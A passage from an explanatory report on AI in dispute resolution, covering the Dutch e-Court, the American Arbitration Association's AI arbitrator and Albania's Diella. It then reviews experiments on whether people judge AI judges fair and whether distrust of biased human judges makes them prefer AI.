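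The public could learn little about how e-Court's awards turned out. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2018), a set of written answers to members of parliament, the minister said e-Court had refused to tell him its caseload because the number was commercially sensitive. The courts' systems did not record how many awards they had approved. The insurers that brought cases in 2017 each brought from 6,500 to more than 20,000, though not every summons led to an award. Netjes and Lodder's total of 20,000 may therefore be too low.

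Like the Estonian robot judge, e-Court appears to have been misreported abroad. Net Group's article says the Dutch "e-justice system" has an AI that makes its own decisions in some debt cases. This apparently refers to e-Court, which was never part of the state's justice system.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The most ambitious current system is the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, in which AI does a larger share of the reasoning and a human makes the final decision. The association, a non-profit that has administered more than eight million disputes since 1926, opened the system to users in November 2025. It at first limited the system to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide without a hearing, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The developers trained the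 system on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025).

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), both parties consent to let an AI make a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator reviews and finalises. The claimant pays $2,500 and files evidence and arguments, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply. The AI summarises each side's submissions, and both sides can correct the summaries. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons, and the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft.

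The American Arbitration Association says that a human always decides the outcome, and its rules are consistent with that. *AI Arbitrator*, its guide for users, explains that the arbitrator edits the AI's summary of the key issues and comments on its analysis of them before the AI drafts the award. On the scale of automation, this system drafts the judgment for a human to adopt.

Yet the AI in the American procedure has more influence than the drafting model in Shenzhen, where the judge decides first. It proposes an outcome and gives reasons before the arbitrator decides, so the arbitrator needs a reason to disagree. The AI also selects the human arbitrator from the association's list, although a party can object to one who seems biased.

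A losing party cannot find out whether the human arbitrator rewrote half of the AI's draft or approved it unread. The parties see the summaries and the final award, but the association does not show them the draft or the AI's analysis of the issues. The rules also bar them from calling the arbitrator to testify in later court proceedings. After the award, the arbitrator can correct typing and calculation errors but cannot reconsider the decision.

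*The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the large American law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the AI arbitration system had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it.

This makes the claims about its speed hard to assess. The American Arbitration Association cites early results in which cases finished 20 to 25 per cent faster. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports a more optimistic figure from the association, a drop from 60–75 days to 30–45. But the rules allow the parties up to 40 business days, or eight weeks, for their filings alone, so a case could finish in 45 days only if they filed early.

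Consent is a stronger safeguard here than it was at e-Court. Two construction firms can usually read a contract and negotiate its terms, and either can insist on a human arbitrator. But the association expects to eventually extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes. In those disputes, a company has often written the arbitration clause and the other side has accepted it without reading it. If companies put AI-led arbitration into their standard terms, consent would protect the other side about as little as it protected Dutch insurance customers, who did have a month to opt out.

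### Arbitrators who use AI without an announced system

Some decision-makers already rely on AI without any official scheme. In the American case *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the challenge to an arbitration award depends on whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has delegated his job. Bloomberg Government calls it the first case in which a court has been asked to clarify that point. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI.

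An arbitrator's reliance on AI is hard to prove. An invented precedent may reveal it, but a competent draft probably won't. The American Arbitration Association advises arbitrators to exercise independent judgment, check AI output against trusted sources and tell the parties which tools they use, but the effect of this guidance depends on arbitrators' honesty.

Viljar Peep, who manages judicial reform at Estonia's justice ministry, said in July 2025 that nobody really knew how the country's legal professionals were using freely available AI tools. A list of official deployments in state courts therefore understates how much AI contributes to decisions, perhaps by a wide margin.

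### Albania's Diella

Efficiency was the main reason for all of these systems. Albania's government gave distrust of officials as its reason for using AI, but in public procurement rather than in court. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as the minister responsible for procurement and said it would make government tenders completely free of corruption. Supporters of AI adjudication make the same argument about judges.

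Diella's announced task was to help choose which companies win public contracts. It is not a court, which hears two sides of a dispute and rules on their legal rights. A company that loses a tender unfairly still has to complain to a review body or a judge.

The National Agency for Information Society built Diella. In December 2025 its director and her deputy were under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged public tenders. The allegations concerned the officials' conduct, not Diella's output. But the case exposes a gap in Rama's argument, because people who cannot bribe a program can still try to bribe those who build it, buy its components or decide what data it receives.

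### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

Supporters of these systems often appeal to trust, but there is little evidence that anyone has measured the public's trust in them. The closest is a survey of people who work in arbitration, the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), conducted with the legal research company Jus Mundi. It found that professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. Using AI may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted AI may have been quicker to adopt it. The respondents also earn their living from arbitration, so their views are weak evidence of what a debtor or an employee who has just lost a case would think.

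| System | Who decides | How a party can object | What is published | Was public trust measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian payment orders | Software prepares the order by fixed rules; court staff check jurisdiction and delivery | Object before the deadline, which ends the simplified procedure | The statute and an official description that does not expressly mention the semi-automated decision | No survey known |
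| Dutch e-Court (suspended in 2018) | Software if the debtor did not respond; otherwise a human arbitrator | Choose a state court within a month, or file a defence within the set week | Procedural rules and, from early 2018, some awards and a list of arbitrators; no caseload figures | No survey known |
| American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator | AI drafts the award; a human arbitrator finalises it | Refuse consent at the start, correct the AI's summaries, or object to the human arbitrator; afterwards, ask for clerical corrections | The rules; case materials are confidential, and even the parties do not see the AI's draft | Only trust in legal AI among arbitration professionals |

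## Do people think AI judges are fair?

In most studies, people rate an AI judge as less fair than a human one, but the difference is moderate and depends on how much of the decision the AI makes. Researchers have mainly asked members of the public about imaginary cases. Hardly any of the evidence comes from litigants whose cases an AI has decided.

### How a vignette experiment works

A vignette experiment is a study in which researchers randomly give people different versions of a short story and ask them to rate it. One version might put a tenant's eviction case before a human judge and another before an AI, with the rest of the story unchanged. Usually each person reads only one version. Because chance determines who reads which version, the groups should be similar on average in age, politics and opinion of the courts. If one group gives clearly lower ratings, the change in the story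 is the likely reason.

Real courts rarely allow such a clean comparison. They tend to automate their simplest cases first, so a survey of actual litigants would mix up the effect of the AI with the effect of having an easy case. The experiment avoids this problem, but its participants judge only a description of a court. Their ratings are evidence about perceived legitimacy and can't show which judge decides better.

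Researchers report the result in points on the rating scale or as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### The human-AI fairness gap

The human-AI fairness gap is the difference in how fair people rate the same procedure when a human judge runs it and when an AI does. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) measured it in two large American experiments.

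The first study, in September 2020, had 1,710 participants, whom a survey firm selected to match the US population in age, gender, race and politics. Each read one of three stories in which a decision goes against John Smith, aged 25. In the first, an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera with an alleged smudge on the lens. In the second, a court denies him bail on a drug charge. In the third, he receives 15 years, the maximum sentence for manslaughter, after a bank teller had a fatal heart attack when he robbed her.

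Chen and colleagues varied three features of each story:

- The decision came from either a human or an algorithm, and the story said that both were highly competent.
- John either had a hearing or did not. A hearing before the algorithm meant speaking to a computer, which transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions.
- The decision was either interpretable or not. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart that anyone could retrace, while the other kind was too complex to describe in simple terms.

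Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.466 points lower than the human. A hearing raised the score by 0.297 points and an interpretable decision by 0.305. The gap was about the same in all three stories, although Chen and colleagues had thought people might object more to an algorithm in sentencing, where the stakes are higher and the judge has to weigh blame.

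The type of case affected the ratings more than the type of judge did. In the published regression, the human arbitrator in the camera case scored about 3.6, while the algorithm that sentenced John to 15 years in prison scored about 4.4. The stories differ in too many ways to say why, but Chen and colleagues suggest that people may find private arbitration less fair than a public court. If so, bodies such as the American Arbitration Association are introducing AI in a setting that people already view with some suspicion.

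The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. On average, they rated the human judge's fairness at about 4.8 and the algorithm's at about 4.2. The gap was 0.578 points, or a *d* of roughly 0.33 when calculated from the published standard error. The midpoint of the scale was 4, so participants on average rated even the algorithm as slightly fair.

### Hearings and interpretable decisions

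The larger experiment also found that people see value in a hearing even before a machine. A hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.287 points overall and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.295, and neither effect differed reliably between the human judge and the algorithm. Together, the two increases are about as large as the whole fairness gap, so an algorithm that gave John a hearing and an interpretable decision scored about the same as a human judge who gave him neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting" and think it could be practical because hearings before an AI may cost less than hearings before a person.

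The gap closes only in that uneven comparison. If the human judge also holds a hearing and gives an interpretable decision, he again seems fairer, by about as much as before. The hearing added 0.36 points for the human and 0.23 for the algorithm, though chance could explain the difference. Offsetting would therefore help most where people now get no hearing, as in the unanswered debt cases at e-Court. The tenant already has a right to a hearing before the local judge, so promising one before an AI would not make the AI seem fairer than the judge.

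Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a court could abuse their finding. It could hold long hearings that never affect the result, as in the settlement conference MacCoun describes, or give soothing but false explanations.

### Why people rate the algorithm lower

Chen and colleagues asked participants four more questions about the decision-maker and used the answers to look for the source of the gap. Their method, mediation analysis, estimates how much of an effect is explained by another belief. If people rate the algorithm as less fair only because they expect it to make more mistakes, then people who expect the same number of mistakes from the human and the algorithm should rate them as equally fair.

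| Belief about the decision-maker | Share of the fairness gap it explains |
|---|---|
| It makes accurate decisions | 29.3% |
| It considered all the relevant facts | 27.3% |
| It understood John's perspective | 12.0% |
| John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments | 2.0% |

The small share for voice is surprising, since research on procedural justice has put so much weight on being heard. Participants cared about hearings, but they did not think the algorithm was much worse at providing them. They mainly doubted its accuracy and thoroughness, even though the story described it as very accurate. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap could shrink or even reverse in areas where algorithms can be shown to be more accurate.

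That conclusion is less certain than the gap itself. The researchers randomly assigned the judge but not participants' beliefs, so the percentages depend on assumptions that Chen and colleagues describe as strong and impossible to verify. Participants also rated fairness before answering the other questions, so some may have chosen answers that justified their rating.

None of the four questions was about whether the decision-maker was impartial, which is a more important omission for AI adjudication. Some participants may have thought the algorithm was less biased than a judge but still marked it down for carelessness, and the experiment cannot separate these opinions.

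### Trust and willingness to go to court

*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 608 and 1,214 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants imagined that they and their spouse had agreed to divorce, and that either an experienced local judge or a fully automated AI system would handle the case.

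Trust in this study was the average of four ratings, each from 1 to 9, of how fair, unbiased, trustworthy and predictable the judge seemed. In the second experiment, the human judge scored 6.58 and the algorithm 5.65 (*d* = 0.53). The first experiment gave almost identical figures.

The difference in willingness to go to court was about twice as large. On a scale from 1 to 11, participants rated their likelihood of submitting the case at 8.30 with the human judge and 5.36 with the algorithm, a *d* of 1.04. Answers about the algorithm also varied more, so some people were quite willing to use it. Participants expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper, but on average they were still less willing to use it.

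Americans are less optimistic about efficiency when asked about real courts. 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong* reports a poll by the National Center for State Courts in which 31 per cent expected AI to help state courts work faster and more efficiently, and 18 per cent didn't know.

Yalcin and colleagues also varied how complicated the divorce was. Some participants read about technical complications, such as a mortgage and unequal shares in the property, and others read about emotional ones, such as a spouse's mental health problems. Trust in the algorithm was lowest in the emotional version, which fits earlier findings that people credit machines with thinking but not feeling. But the effect was very small, accounting for 1 per cent or less of the variation in trust. In the second experiment, both kinds of complication also reduced trust in the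 human judge.

An agreed divorce is a poor test of the impartiality argument for AI judges. The spouses want the same outcome, so neither has much reason to fear that the judge will favour the other. That fear is more plausible in the case of the tenant and her landlord, who want opposite things. Averaging the four ratings also hides whether participants thought the algorithm was less biased but less trustworthy than the judge.

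### Which part of the decision AI makes

Chen's and Yalcin's groups compared a human judge with a fully automated one, although courts mostly use AI to assist judges. In *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) surveyed 269 Lithuanians about partial automation as well. The survey had no random assignment. It divided a judge's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it, which includes writing it up. For each stage, respondents chose which of five levels of automation, from none to full, would best ensure a fair verdict.

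Respondents favoured more automation for gathering information than for any other stage. About 40 per cent chose the intermediate level for this stage, in which a computer collects material and highlights what is relevant for the judge. Only 17 to 21 per cent chose that level for the other stages, where a low level was the most common choice. On the five-point scale, the preferred level fell by about half a point after the first stage and then stayed flat.

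Barysė and Sarel had expected people to trust algorithms more with analysis than with gathering facts. They suggest that search engines have made automated research familiar, or that people fear a judge will look only for material that supports a first impression. If the second explanation is right, people value a machine's impartiality in gathering facts but still want a person to decide.

Lawyers were more sceptical than others about automating the implementation stage. They may know more about what can go wrong there, but Barysė and Sarel point out that lawyers may also be protecting their income. The study can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers recruited through a legal news site, Facebook groups and personal contacts, and only about a fifth of respondents were lawyers.

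*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that human involvement makes AI more acceptable. In the experiment, 264 people rated a legal decision, and only the description of its source varied. They rated both the procedure and the judge's treatment of the parties as less fair when told that the decision came from an AI judge. When they believed that a human and an AI had decided together, they rated the decision much as they rated a human one.

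If the groups were equal in size, each had about 88 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference as small as the one in Chen's bail study. It is therefore stronger evidence that people prefer a hybrid to a fully automated judge than that they regard a hybrid as equal to a human. People also can't tell from the label "hybrid" how much the human contributed. A court could use that label whether its judges sign every AI draft or rewrite them.

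### Mock jurors choosing between a judge and an AI

In Japan, people who heard from a judge and an AI at the same time showed no preference for either. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two online experiments run in December 2023, with 1,735 and 1,731 participants. Participants imagined deciding a murder case under Japan's system, in which citizens sit with professional judges and help decide both guilt and sentence. They chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (a suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

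Before choosing a sentence, participants saw conflicting recommendations from a veteran judge and an AI trained on case law. For half of them, the judge recommended prison and the AI recommended a suspended sentence. The other half saw the reverse. If people deferred more to the judge, the first group should have given harsher sentences than the second.

Watamura and colleagues predicted that people would follow the judge when a case called for sympathy, but they found no sign of that in either experiment. The facts of the crime did make a large difference. In the first experiment, a woman who killed her violent husband received an average of 3.43, compared with 5.20 for a woman who was fed up with her sick husband. In the second, the averages were 3.64 for a man whose terminally ill mother wanted to die and 5.98 for one whose mother had pressed him to move out.

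The researchers interpret the result as equal deference to the judge and the AI, but it is just as consistent with participants ignoring both. To tell which was true, they would have needed a third group that received no recommendations, or one in which the judge and the AI agreed. About half of the participants also failed a check on whether they had read the story properly, which left 787 and 860 people in the main analyses.

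### Objections and hopes in a German survey

Ratings don't show why people object to an AI judge. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) asked 488 Germans in June 2025 to explain their views in their own words. The sample matched the population in age, gender and education. In the survey's scenario, which closely resembles the tenant's case, a tenant and a landlord each get legal advice from generative AI, fail to agree and go to court, where another AI tool handles the dispute without a human judge.

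Respondents worried most often that the AI in court would make mistakes, and next most often that it would lack a human element. One objected that AI "does not have ethical or moral thinking". Respondents mainly hoped it would save time and, after that, money. Fewer hoped for more neutral decisions, the benefit that matters most to people who support AI judges because they distrust human ones.

When asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, respondents averaged 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is slightly favourable. Kieslich and colleagues also cite a German survey by Brauner and others in which people rated deciding legal cases as a high-risk use of AI with little benefit to society. People may be more open to an AI that settles a rent dispute than to the general idea of AI deciding cases. The rent scenario also leaves open whether the AI's solution is binding, which may have made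 it easier to accept.

People who thought AI recommendations were generally fair were more likely to accept the risks. How fair people thought the German legal system was made no detectable difference. The study measured acceptance of AI, but it had no comparison group with a human judge, so it can't show whether people prefer AI.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Case | Role of the AI | Task | Result |
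|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1,710 and 5,086, US | Refund, bail or sentencing; bail only | Decides alone | Rate one procedure | AI 0.47 and 0.58 points lower out of 7 |
| Yalcin and colleagues | 608 and 1,214, US | Agreed divorce | Decides alone | Rate one judge; say whether they would go to court | Trust in AI lower (*d* about 0.5); willingness much lower (*d* about 1.0) |
| Barysė and Sarel | 269, Lithuania | None specified | Varies by stage | Choose the fairest level of automation | Most automation for gathering information |
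| Watamura and colleagues | 1,735 and 1,731, Japan (787 and 860 analysed) | Murder | Advises alongside a judge | Choose a sentence | No preference for judge or AI |
| Demir and colleagues | 264, online | A legal decision | Decides alone or with a human | Rate one decision | AI alone less fair; hybrid similar to human |
| Kieslich and colleagues | 488, Germany | Rent dispute | Replaces the judge | Weigh benefits against risks | Slightly favourable, 3.28 out of 5 |

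The AI's role probably explains most of the disagreement. AI is most clearly rated as less fair when it replaces the judge, and the difference shrinks or disappears when a person stays involved. Barysė and Sarel cite an earlier vignette study on policing, school admissions and refugees that found the same pattern. Participants rated software combined with strong human involvement as fairer than either a fully automated or a purely human decision.

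The Japanese participants also had a different task: they had the final say and could use or ignore the AI's opinion, whereas John Smith had to accept the algorithm's decision. People may be happy to consult an AI but reluctant to let it decide for them. Seeing the judge and the AI side by side may matter too, because a person who reads about only one of them has to imagine the other.

The type of case explains less of the fairness gap between human and AI judges. Watamura and colleagues suggest that people value objectivity more in criminal trials than in divorces, but they concede that this may not fully explain the gap, since Chen's group also found it in bail and sentencing decisions. They also suggest that familiarity with tools such as ChatGPT has made people less wary, but Demir and colleagues found in a more recent experiment that people rated AI judges lower than human ones.

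The outcomes also differed, because John always lost while the divorcing couple expected to get what they had agreed. People who lose a case look harder for faults in the procedure, so the gap might have been smaller if the AI had ruled in John's favour. None of the experiments in the table compared winning with losing.

Two European projects may help to separate these explanations. Glavina, in *How Much AI in Courts is Too Much?*, describes a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a system at once to find out which ones affect people's judgments. Bentsen and Johannesson, in *Would People Reject AI Judgments as Being Procedurally Unfair?*, use a representative Norwegian panel to compare AI that supports a judge with AI that decides alone. Neither abstract gives results.

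### Limits of the evidence

Participants in these experiments had nothing at stake. Reading about John's bail took only a few minutes, and about a fifth of those in Chen's second experiment could not correctly recall whether he had been given a hearing. Real litigants pay closer attention and know how their case ended. Chen and colleagues worry that people may be less willing to obey an AI judge, but they measured only ratings. In the Californian research on human authorities, fair treatment was only weakly linked to compliance.

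The participants were also online survey respondents, often in the United States. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that 28 per cent concerned the United States, three times the share of any other country. Only about 12 per cent used survey experiments. Field evidence is even scarcer. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) warns that the use of AI in justice is outpacing independent evidence of its effects on the people it serves.

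Much of the best evidence also predates current AI. In 2020 and 2021, Chen's participants read about an algorithm with "advanced statistical and machine learning techniques" that might follow a flowchart. Today's language models can question a litigant and write pages of fluent reasons. That could reduce the gap by making AI seem more thorough, but it might also make people suspicious of reasons that sound better than they are.

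For someone like the tenant, the most serious limit of these studies is that they compare AI with a competent human judge whom nobody has accused of anything. Chen and colleagues told participants that their bail judges were "very experienced" and highly accurate. Yalcin and colleagues described an experienced judge and assumed a stable legal system without visible dissatisfaction. The judge in the Japanese study was a veteran. The tenant believes that her judge favours landlords, and no participant read about a judge like that. Yalcin and colleagues expect that algorithmic judges may win more trust in countries where the courts have a poor reputation.

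## How distrust of human judges changes the preference

People become much more willing to choose an AI when they expect the human alternative to be biased against them. Most of the evidence comes from hiring and similar decisions, where applicants choose whether a person or an AI assesses them. No published experiment appears to have tested how people choose between an AI and a corrupt judge, so any conclusion about courts is partly inference.

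### Choosing between a biased person and an AI

*Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) reports three online experiments on whether people value an AI for its impartiality. In the first, 118 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies. At one, an experienced manager would decide by personal judgment, and at the other, an AI would decide from large amounts of data. On average, participants rated the AI as more impartial (4.18 on a slider from −10 for the human to +10 for the AI), but 76.7 per cent chose the manager.

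Participants also thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job. One explained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". Of the minority who chose the AI, 93 per cent said they did so because it was less biased.

In the second experiment, 369 people read about a human decision-maker who preferred people of a certain race, gender, age or social class. One group learned that they had the preferred characteristics, another learned that they lacked them, and a third didn't know whether they had them. The alternative was an AI that ignored such characteristics.

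Sixty-three per cent of participants chose the human over the AI when the human was biased in their favour, but only 19 per cent did when the human was biased against them. When participants didn't know the direction of the bias, 63 per cent chose the AI. The bias had much the same effect for hiring, lay-offs, university admission and loans.

Many of these people wanted favourable treatment more than impartiality. The AI was equally impartial in every version, but 81 per cent chose it over a hostile human and only 37 per cent over a friendly one. People who cared only about impartiality would have chosen it in both cases. Because people were randomly assigned a version, at least 44 per cent (81 minus 37) must have been willing to choose the AI over a hostile human but not over a friendly one.

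Participants in this experiment read that the AI was impartial, so they did not have to judge that for themselves. A litigant would have only the word of the court or the company that built the system. Some Germans surveyed by Kieslich and colleagues were unwilling to assume that AI is neutral. One called it "easily manipulated", and another liked its neutral position but pointed out that it has only the information people give it.

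Participants in the third experiment weren't told that the AI was impartial, and the preference for AI was weaker. The 318 participants imagined being a shop manager applying for a better job. Half read that people in their industry respected them, and half that people looked down on them. They then chose whether the store's current manager or a "highly sophisticated" AI would interview them and make the decision. The AI was chosen by 19.3 per cent of the respected group and 41.4 per cent of the disrespected group, so most people who expected disrespect still chose the human.

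The missing promise of impartiality may explain part of the difference from the second experiment, but the stories also differed in other ways. Participants were not told that this particular manager looked down on the applicant. The low-status story also made people feel less qualified than their rivals, which could have affected their choice for reasons unrelated to bias.

All three experiments were about allocating something scarce, such as a job or a loan. The rival applicants were unseen and had no say in who decided. In a trial, the opponent is present, and a bias against a tenant, for example, helps her landlord. A court also has to apply the law, whereas an employer can largely set its own criteria.

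### Guessing at bias from gender or group membership

Litigants rarely know for certain that a judge is biased. The tenant infers bias because her judge is a landlord. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, studied a similar inference among women who had to choose between an algorithm and a human evaluator.

In the first experiment, 76 unemployed American women could each earn 50 cents if an evaluator rated their chances of finding work above another participant's. Each woman chose either an algorithm or a research assistant as her evaluator, and a profile stated the assistant's gender. When the assistant was a man, 66 per cent of the women chose the algorithm, compared with 39 per cent when the assistant was a woman. Among 42 unemployed men, a majority chose the algorithm whatever the assistant's gender.

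In the second experiment, 164 women imagined applying for their dream job. Of these, 46 per cent chose the algorithm when the alternative was a man and 25 per cent when it was a woman. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Pethig and Kroenung recruited 200 more people after first finding no significant difference (44 against 31 per cent), which makes a false positive more likely. However, they disclosed this, and the difference also appeared under a looser rule for excluding inattentive participants.

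Pethig and Kroenung conclude that women choose the algorithm over a man because they think it is more objective. That belief may be mistaken. Pethig and Kroenung based the questions in their first experiment on those of Austria's public employment service, whose algorithm predicted worse job prospects for women than for men with the same characteristics.

In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022), a weaker sign of bias did not change people's preference between a human and an algorithm. Participants in Germany earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (a counting task) and talent (a logic puzzle). They then chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute the tokens between themselves and another player, and received the result in cash. To create possible favouritism, the researchers had asked everyone to choose between a painting by Klee and one by Kandinsky. In one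 version of the experiment, the human decision-maker could see who had chosen the same painting as he had.

Participants chose the algorithm in 63.25 per cent of cases when the human didn't know their taste in paintings, and in 63.89 per cent when he did. Their choice didn't depend on whether the human shared their taste or their opponent's. People may not expect a stranger to cheat them over a painting, especially if he gains nothing by it. The result therefore doesn't contradict the experiments in which participants had a more serious reason to expect bias.

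The study does show that people can prefer an algorithm without fearing discrimination. Participants knew that the algorithm would apply the views of several hundred people surveyed about what a fair division would be, which may have reassured them about its values. They rated its decisions as fair as human ones but were slightly less satisfied with them. They most disliked divisions that fitted no recognisable principle of fairness, and the algorithm was more likely to produce these because it drew its decisions at random, weighted by the survey answers. A court could face the same problem if people welcomed an AI judge for its impartiality and then found its rulings arbitrary.

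Some people may prefer a machine because they expect a human to be justifiably angry with them. In a public-goods game, players could keep their points or pay them into a common fund, and anyone who kept some back was fined. Players could choose whether a computer or a human observer imposed the fine. Those who had kept back a lot preferred the computer when they didn't know how large the fine would be. They were not victims of prejudice, so wanting an AI to decide isn't always evidence that the human would be unfair.

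The table compares the share of people who chose the AI in each experiment.

| Experiment | Decision | AI's share when the human seemed friendly | AI's share when the human seemed hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudy and colleagues, second experiment | Hiring, lay-offs, admission, loans | 37% | 81% |
| Claudy and colleagues, third experiment | Job interview | 19% | 41% |
| Pethig and Kroenung, first experiment (women) | Rating of job prospects | 39% (female evaluator) | 66% (male evaluator) |
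| Pethig and Kroenung, second experiment (women) | Job application | 25% (female evaluator) | 46% (male evaluator) |
| Chugunova and Luhan | Division of earnings | 63% (shared the participant's taste) | 65% (shared the opponent's taste) |

### A model of the choice

A small model can show when a person should prefer the AI. Let *w* be the tenant's chance of winning before an impartial decision-maker. She thinks the judge is biased in her favour with probability *p* and against her with probability *q*. A friendly bias would raise her chance of winning by *g*, and a hostile one would lower it by *l*. Her chance before the judge is then

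*w* + *pg* − *ql*.

Assume for now that the AI is impartial, so that her chance before it is *w*. She may still prefer to have a person decide, as the fairness gap that Chen and colleagues measured suggests most people do. Let *c* be the chance of winning that she would give up to have one. She chooses the AI if

*ql* − *pg* > *c*.

Suppose a tenant has a 60 per cent chance of winning on the merits, and a judge's bias would raise or lower that chance by 30 percentage points. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the judge favours landlords and a 10 per cent chance that he favours tenants. Her chance of winning before the judge is therefore 0.60 + 0.03 − 0.15 = 0.48. Her chance before the AI is 0.60, which is worth 0.55 to her after she subtracts 0.05 for the loss of a human judge, so she chooses the AI.

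Her landlord may hold the same opinion of the judge. The landlord's chance of winning is 40 per cent on the merits but 52 per cent before this judge, so he wants to keep the judge. Both parties distrust the judge's impartiality, but only the tenant has a reason to replace him.

This matters for systems that need the consent of both sides, such as the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. Once a dispute has begun, the party that a biased human decision-maker would favour can refuse to use the AI. The two sides are more likely to agree before a dispute, when neither knows whom the bias would help. But a company that writes an arbitration clause into thousands of contracts can usually predict which side it will be on.

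The simplest version of the model fails to predict one of Claudy's results. If friendly and hostile biases are equally likely and equally strong, they cancel out, so anyone who slightly prefers a human should choose the human. Yet 63 per cent chose the AI in that situation.

One possible reason is that people are confident in their cases. Someone who thinks she has a 90 per cent chance on the merits can gain at most 10 points from a friendly judge but could lose 30 or more to a hostile one. If a 10-point gain and a 30-point loss are equally likely, she loses 10 points on average, more than the 5 she would give up for a human judge. Someone with a weak case could gain more from a biased judge than she could lose. People may also mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, or want impartial treatment for its own sake. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

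The model also leaves out any concern for the other side. A landlord who thinks biased judging is unfair, even when it helps him, would choose the AI although it lowers his chance of winning. Claudy's second experiment suggests that such people exist, since 37 per cent turned down a human who was biased in their favour. Some of them may have acted on principle, though others may have thought they would do just as well on merit.

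### Race and judges who use AI

Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) provide the closest courtroom evidence in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,800 Americans, with about equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and white participants, because Black and Hispanic Americans have reported less trust in the courts than white Americans. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. The judge relied only on their own expertise, combined it with an AI tool, or relied completely on the tool.

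People saw judges as somewhat less legitimate the more those judges relied on AI. On a five-point scale, average legitimacy fell from 3.32 for judges who relied on their expertise alone to 3.24 for those who combined it with AI and 3.14 for those who relied completely on AI. The drop from 3.32 to 3.14 is a Cohen's *d* of about 0.4, calculated from the published standard deviations.

The drop might have been larger if the questions had been only about the judge in the story. Most of the legitimacy scale was about judges in general, and one short story is unlikely to change those opinions much. When participants instead picked words such as "honesty" or "biased" to describe what they had read, the balance of positive over negative words fell from 7.20 to 5.59 and then to 1.41.

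The paper's abstract emphasises race and reports that Black participants saw more fairness in AI-assisted decisions than the others did. For legitimacy, the data don't show that race changed the effect of AI, because the interaction between race and the judge's use of AI was not significant (*p* = 0.183). Black participants gave judges the highest average legitimacy rating, at 3.30, compared with 3.21 among white and 3.19 among Hispanic participants, but these averages include judges who used no AI.

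For ratings of procedural justice, the effect of AI differed by race, and these racial differences themselves differed between bail and sentencing (a significant three-way interaction). The table shows the average ratings out of 5.

| Decision and participants | Expertise only | Expertise and AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, Black | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.09 |
| Bail, Hispanic | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.21 |
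| Bail, white | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.15 |
| Sentencing, Black | 3.59 | 3.32 | 3.49 |
| Sentencing, Hispanic | 3.44 | 3.37 | 3.09 |
| Sentencing, white | 3.41 | 3.37 | 3.21 |

Complete reliance on AI lowered Black participants' ratings by 0.39 points for bail, the largest drop in any group, but by only 0.10 points for sentencing, the smallest drop. Fine and colleagues suggest that Black participants may see AI as a limit on judges' discretion in sentencing. That doesn't explain why they reacted so badly to AI in bail decisions, where judges also have discretion, or why, in sentencing, they rated a judge who combined expertise with AI below one who relied entirely on AI.

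These results don't settle whether people who distrust judges prefer AI. Race was a poor substitute for distrust in this sample, because the group the researchers expected to trust judges least rated judges' legitimacy highest. Participants also gave their opinion of judges only after reading about one, so the researchers couldn't compare people who had trusted the courts beforehand with people who hadn't. And a human judge was still in charge in every version, even when the judge simply followed the tool.

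Participants who thought judges trusted AI tools tended to trust the tools more themselves, and this link was strongest among Black participants. This counts against the idea that people turn to AI because they have given up on judges, since people who wanted AI to replace untrustworthy judges would have little reason to care whether judges approved of it. But the result is only a correlation, and people may assume that judges share their own views.

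### Whether distrust of people becomes trust in AI

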